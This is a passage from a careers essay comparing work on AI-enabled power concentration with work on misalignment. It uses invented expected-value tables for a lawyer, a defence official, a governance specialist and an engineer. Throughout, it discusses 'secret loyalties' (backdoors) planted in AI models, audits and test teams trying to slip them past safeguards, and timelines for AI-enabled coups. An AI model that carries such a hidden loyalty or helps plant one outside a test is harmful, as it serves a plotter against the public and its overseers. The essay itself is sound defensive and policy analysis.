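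Neglectedness might make it worth that much. The September 2025 count was about 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical AI safety, and an earlier illustration used 18 for power-concentration work. If the two problems are equally bad, and doubling the effort would solve the same share of each, a unit of power-concentration work is worth about 28 times as much (500/18). But if people who protect checks and balances in general contribute another 100 full-time equivalents (also an invented figure), the ratio falls to about 4.2 (500/118). If doubling the effort would also solve only half as large a share of the power-concentration problem, the ratio falls to 2.1, and the lawyer should work on misalignment.

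So the answer depends on solvability, which is hard to judge while so few people have tried anything.

The two jobs also overlap. A law that makes AI companies disclose what their models can do would help against both risks. Other policies reduce one risk but increase the other. Some people who worry about misalignment want a single project to develop advanced AI, since one project is easier to regulate and has nobody to race. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that even a second project provides an independent check, because each project's AI could inspect the other's for secret loyalties. He wanted two or three projects, not ten. A lawyer hired to work on misalignment could therefore greatly affect power concentration by writing rules for a national AI project.

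### Expertise that is worth more in one field

The best reply to the objection is that lawyers aren't interchangeable. If an AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, a lawyer who specialises in injuries from defective products would have much less to do, but a constitutional lawyer would still have to work out whether a president can order the system to ignore a court. Someone who studies civil-military relations (how governments control their armed forces) would still have to work out who should command it.

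These specialists would produce different amounts in the two fields, so output no longer cancels out of the comparison. If the constitutional lawyer would produce 3 units on power concentration and 1 on misalignment, the expected gains before accounting for replaceability are 8% × 3 = 0.24 and 20% × 1 = 0.20. Power concentration is then slightly better, even if a unit of output is worth the same in both fields.

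The calculation is less clear for other specialists. For example, competition lawyers already work on concentrated power, but Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she doesn't expect antitrust work to produce the checks that an economy full of AI labour would need. A competition lawyer would have the right training but would have to work on different questions.

### What "well placed" could mean

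80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is so young and badly executed plans could backfire. For anyone who is well placed, it says direct work is "pretty likely to be your best option".

80,000 Hours doesn't define "well placed", which makes the advice nearly circular, since a person could count as well placed simply because this work is their best option. It does say that people should probably work on something else if they lack good judgement about how the work could backfire, or if they have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback.

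Longview Philanthropy judges applications by more concrete criteria. It looks for a believable account of how the work would reduce the risk, some evidence of success at similar work, sound decisions on a sensitive subject, and an understanding of how the project could go wrong. It also prefers projects that produce something useful in months rather than years. A funder has to apply these criteria to strangers, so they are probably a better test than self-assessment.

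A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on the risk by 2027, but expected the first 50 to have a rough time because so much of the work still needs defining. This suggests that being well placed for this work also means being able to cope with an unclear job.

A constitutional lawyer might be well placed if they could answer one of the open questions about law-following AI by the summer, had an employer or funder who would let them do the work, and knew someone sensible who would read the draft before publication. An equally able lawyer who knew nobody in the field would not be well placed yet, but could meet people fairly quickly. 80,000 Hours suggests that a key step for now might be to follow the organisations and researchers in the area and watch for ways to get involved.

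### Where Davidson and Hadshar would send people

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, before Forethought published its report on coups, Davidson thought the best place to work was inside the leading AI companies. One job he described was writing the model spec for AI systems that the company uses internally. A researcher studying secret loyalties may need an AI's help to plant one in a test model, so the spec needs rules that allow this but require the AI to refuse to plant one in a product.

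The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that most AI governance organisations had no programme on power concentration, and suggested persuading one to hire somebody to work on it. Davidson also said that congressional staff could look for chances to use Congress's subpoena power, and ask how companies train their models, whether anything has slipped past their safeguards, and whether a test team has managed to get a secret loyalty past them.

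Davidson suggested a wider range of options in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a transcript of the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). Besides AI companies, he mentioned research organisations with links to government, such as RAND, and said that outside bodies should certify that models have no hidden loyalties. He knew of none doing this at the time, but expected governments to demand it eventually. For "the right person", he suggested working with the military on principles for autonomous systems, but warned that doing it badly could put people off the whole subject.

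Hadshar was less specific about employers, and told 80,000 Hours that she had more confidence in broad objectives than in particular projects. She wanted AI tools that check facts and make forecasts, access to the best models for legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, law-following AI, and procurement rules for government. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, recorded on 18 December 2025, Hadshar considers audits for secret loyalties useful but narrower, because they help against only some routes to concentrated power.

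She also thought the work suits "particular temperaments". Researchers who need to publish whatever they think is true may be a poor fit, because the subject is political and careless wording can turn one party against a sensible safeguard. Her 80,000 Hours profile began as an article about coups. She broadened it partly because she had come to care more about other routes to concentrated power, and partly because a duller title would provoke less conflict.

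Davidson agrees about the language. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he recommends talking about "system integrity" in many settings, meaning that a system does what its makers claim and nobody has tampered with it.

Their advice about where to work differs mainly because Davidson focused on coups, while Hadshar also worries about economic dominance and about people losing the ability to understand events. If Davidson's emphasis is right, machine-learning engineers and security staff have more to offer. If Hadshar's is right, the field needs more people who understand legislatures and courts, and software developers who can build tools for them. Both work at Forethought, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Davidson's interviews are also older, and researchers have since published several of the technical agendas he asked for.

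### Four people and their options

The table applies the formula to four people. All the numbers are invented for illustration. "Output" is how much more the person would achieve in a year than the next-best candidate, so it already allows for replaceability. "Chance" is the probability of getting the post within a year if the person prepares only for that option. A unit of each kind of work has the same value. The numbers are for comparing one person's options, so they don't show that a defence official is more useful than a lawyer.

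| Person | Option | Output | Chance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional lawyer | Specialist post on power concentration | 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| | AI governance post on misalignment | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| | AI governance post with half the time on power concentration | 2 | 15% | **0.30** |
| Defence official with a clearance | Transfer to a post on rules for autonomous weapons | 6 | 15% | **0.90** |
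| | Think-tank post on power concentration | 2 | 30% | 0.60 |
| | Government post on misaligned AI | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Corporate-governance specialist | Post designing internal controls at an AI company | 5 | 8% | **0.40** |
| | Post at an outside auditor | 1.5 | 20% | 0.30 |
| | AI governance post on misalignment | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Machine-learning engineer | Alignment post | 5 | 15% | **0.75** |
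| | Post on secret loyalties | 5 | 8% | 0.40 |
| | Policy post on power concentration, after retraining | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

### The constitutional lawyer

The lawyer has practised for 15 years and knows the law on presidential power. Their best option is the mixed post, because more organisations work on AI governance in general than specialise in power concentration. The lawyer could follow Wiblin's suggestion and persuade a general governance organisation that power concentration deserves half a post.

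There is plenty to do in that half. Davidson told AXRP that someone should work out who has legal authority over buying automated military systems and who would by default have a say in what those systems are loyal to. He also wants people to draft contracts between governments and AI companies, since Forethought's recommendations are still very general.

The result depends on the employer's permission. Without it, the mixed post is unavailable, and the specialist post is only slightly better than the misalignment post. If the chance of getting the specialist post then fell below about 6.7%, the lawyer should work on misalignment. Even with the mixed post available, the lawyer should work on misalignment if a unit of that work were worth more than 1.8 units of power-concentration work. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greater danger could easily believe that.

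A professor of constitutional law could take a course buy-out instead of resigning. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call offered to pay for these buy-outs, which release an academic from teaching. The professor would give up much less this way and could return to teaching if the work went badly.

### The defence official

The official buys equipment for the armed forces and already has a security clearance. The transfer is the best option in the table, despite the low odds, because very few people could do the job. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that he would like military experts to agree on principles such as obedience to the law and distributed control, and then work out a procurement process that is practical but still prevents coups. An outsider would struggle to make that process practical.

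If the official's superiors decided what to examine and weren't interested in who controls the weapons, output in the new post might fall from 6 units to 2. The expected gain would then be 0.30, and the think tank would be the better choice. The break-even output is 4 units. The official can probably learn a lot beforehand about how much discretion the post allows by asking whoever held it last.

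Leaving government also has a drawback that the table omits. An official who moves to a think tank loses day-to-day knowledge of military programmes and may lose their security clearance, unless the new employer sponsors it. The transfer is easier to undo, so the official should probably try it first.

Government work on misaligned AI isn't far behind, and some of it helps with both problems. An off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation protects against both a malfunctioning system and one that a plotter controls. A test that only measures whether weapons follow their commander's orders would help with misalignment but wouldn't protect against a disloyal commander.

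### The corporate-governance specialist

The specialist has spent a decade advising boards. Although posts inside AI companies are rare, they have the highest expected gain for the specialist because controls on senior executives have to work from inside the company.

Contracts with governments would be part of the job. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that private companies have little legitimacy in trying to constrain a government, so he suggested justifying monitoring on safety grounds instead. A company can't guarantee that a very powerful AI is safe without some monitoring, and monitoring for accidental misbehaviour would also reveal illegal instructions. This argument is correct, but officials might still reject it for classified work because they would not want a supplier to see what they were doing.

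The answer changes if the chief executive can ignore the specialist, because the auditor's post and the misalignment post are both better if the specialist would produce less than 3.75 units of output. Before accepting, the specialist should ask who could dismiss them and whether they would report to independent directors. Someone who reports only to the chief executive might produce well under 3.75 units, and could do harm if the company used their appointment to reassure regulators.

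This specialist's misalignment post scores as well as the auditor's because a board that can question executives about safety can also question them about control. Comparative advantage therefore matters less in this specialist's choice than in the constitutional lawyer's.

### The machine-learning engineer

The engineer would be equally productive in alignment and in research on secret loyalties, because the experiments are similar. Alignment looks better only because it has more jobs.

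This is the easiest of the four results to overturn. The engineer should switch if a unit of work on secret loyalties is worth more than about 1.9 units of alignment work, and the difference could well be that large because so few people study deliberate tampering. The table treats the two units as equal for convenience, not as an estimate. The engineer should also switch if their chance of getting a post on secret loyalties is above 15%, as it might be for someone with experience of auditing models.

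The engineer also doesn't have to work at an AI company. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that outside organisations could also study when defenders can catch a secret loyalty. An alignment organisation might let a new employee do this, since it would also learn how well its own auditing methods work.

In the table, moving into policy is a poor choice for the engineer, who would first have to retrain and then compete with people who have worked in government for years.

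### Retraining when time may be short

Retraining uses up time in which a person could have been working with the skills they already have. Let *H* be the number of years in which the work can still make a difference, and *T* the number of years that retraining takes. Someone who keeps their present skills produces H·q_old in total, and someone who retrains produces (H − T)·q_new. Retraining is therefore better only if

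q_new / q_old > H / (H − T)

The table gives the smallest ratio of new to old yearly output at which retraining breaks even.

| Years left, *H* | Three months of study | One year | Three years, as for an American law degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.50 | Never |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.18 |

A lawyer who spends three months learning how companies train AI models needs to become only slightly more productive to justify the time, even if few years are left. But an engineer who starts a law degree with five years left has to become 2.5 times as productive to justify it.

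Nobody knows *H*. Longview Philanthropy thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could plausibly occur within five years. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that he would guess about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, compared with around 2% for a coup if he ignored AI. He also thought a coup within five years was possible. AI research might be automated after three years, a few people might control superhuman AI after four, and they might use it to take power a year later. These opinions are consistent with both a short *H* and a long one.

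*H* also depends on the route to power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that an AI company could face a significant risk of secret loyalties within a couple of years, while automating the armed forces would probably take longer. Someone who spends three years retraining might therefore be too late to help design the first safeguards against secret loyalties, but in time to work on military command. If a takeover is gradual, *H* can be shorter than the takeover itself. In Davidson's example, a leader might need ten years to secure absolute power but be practically unstoppable after four, so *H* is four years.

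Uncertainty about *H* makes retraining look somewhat better than a short timeline alone would. Suppose *H* is equally likely to be 3 or 20 years. A person who keeps their present skills has 11.5 useful years on average, and one who retrains for three years has 8.5, so retraining breaks even at a ratio of 1.35. However, work in the next few years may be worth more than later work, because governments and companies are still choosing their rules. If each of the first three years counted double, the break-even ratio would rise to about 1.71.

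Short timelines therefore favour people who can use skills they already have, such as the lawyer, the official and the corporate-governance specialist. They mostly need to learn about AI, and can do some of that in the evenings. The case for long retraining is strongest for students, who have few skills to give up and will have to train in something anyway.

### Contributing from a current job

The lawyer would produce 3 units a year in a full-time specialist post. If they spent a tenth of their time on the same work in their present job and were just as productive per hour, they would produce 0.3 units a year, which equals the highest expected gain in their part of the table. They could do this without winning a specialist post, and they could still apply for one.

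But someone who spends a tenth of their time on this work may produce less than a tenth of a full-timer's output. If the lawyer needed half of that time to keep up with developments in AI, they would produce only 0.15 units. Part-time work is better suited to tasks that don't change every month, such as writing a legal article on who may interpret the law for a government AI, than to tracking the latest contracts.

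Security staff at AI companies may not need extra time. Many of them concentrate on preventing model theft, which means controlling who can copy a model, but secret loyalties make it just as important to control who can change it. Davidson suggested on AXRP that security staff pitch their own team a project to list the measures that would best prevent unauthorised changes. If their manager agreed, the project would become part of their job.

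Davidson also wants other employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to look for positive evidence that nobody at their company could plant a secret loyalty. He is nervous about an employee secretly adding code to stop a coup, because that is so similar to adding a secret loyalty. He told 80,000 Hours that staff could push for companies to jointly commit, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, to publishing assessments of what models can do and how companies manage the risks.

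Someone in AI governance might make a useful contribution in an hour. Before sending out a bill on misalignment, they could check who would control the most capable models under it, and who could stop that person from misusing them. If nobody could, they might propose giving the legislature and the courts access as well. Davidson's example was to give 100 members of each party in Congress access to the best AI for political strategy, which would spread the advantage without making the system public.

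Part-time work also helps people judge their personal fit. A lawyer can write a memo on government AI without leaving their job, and will learn more about their likely output than they would by only filling in a table like the one above. If the memo is good, they can also show it to an employer.
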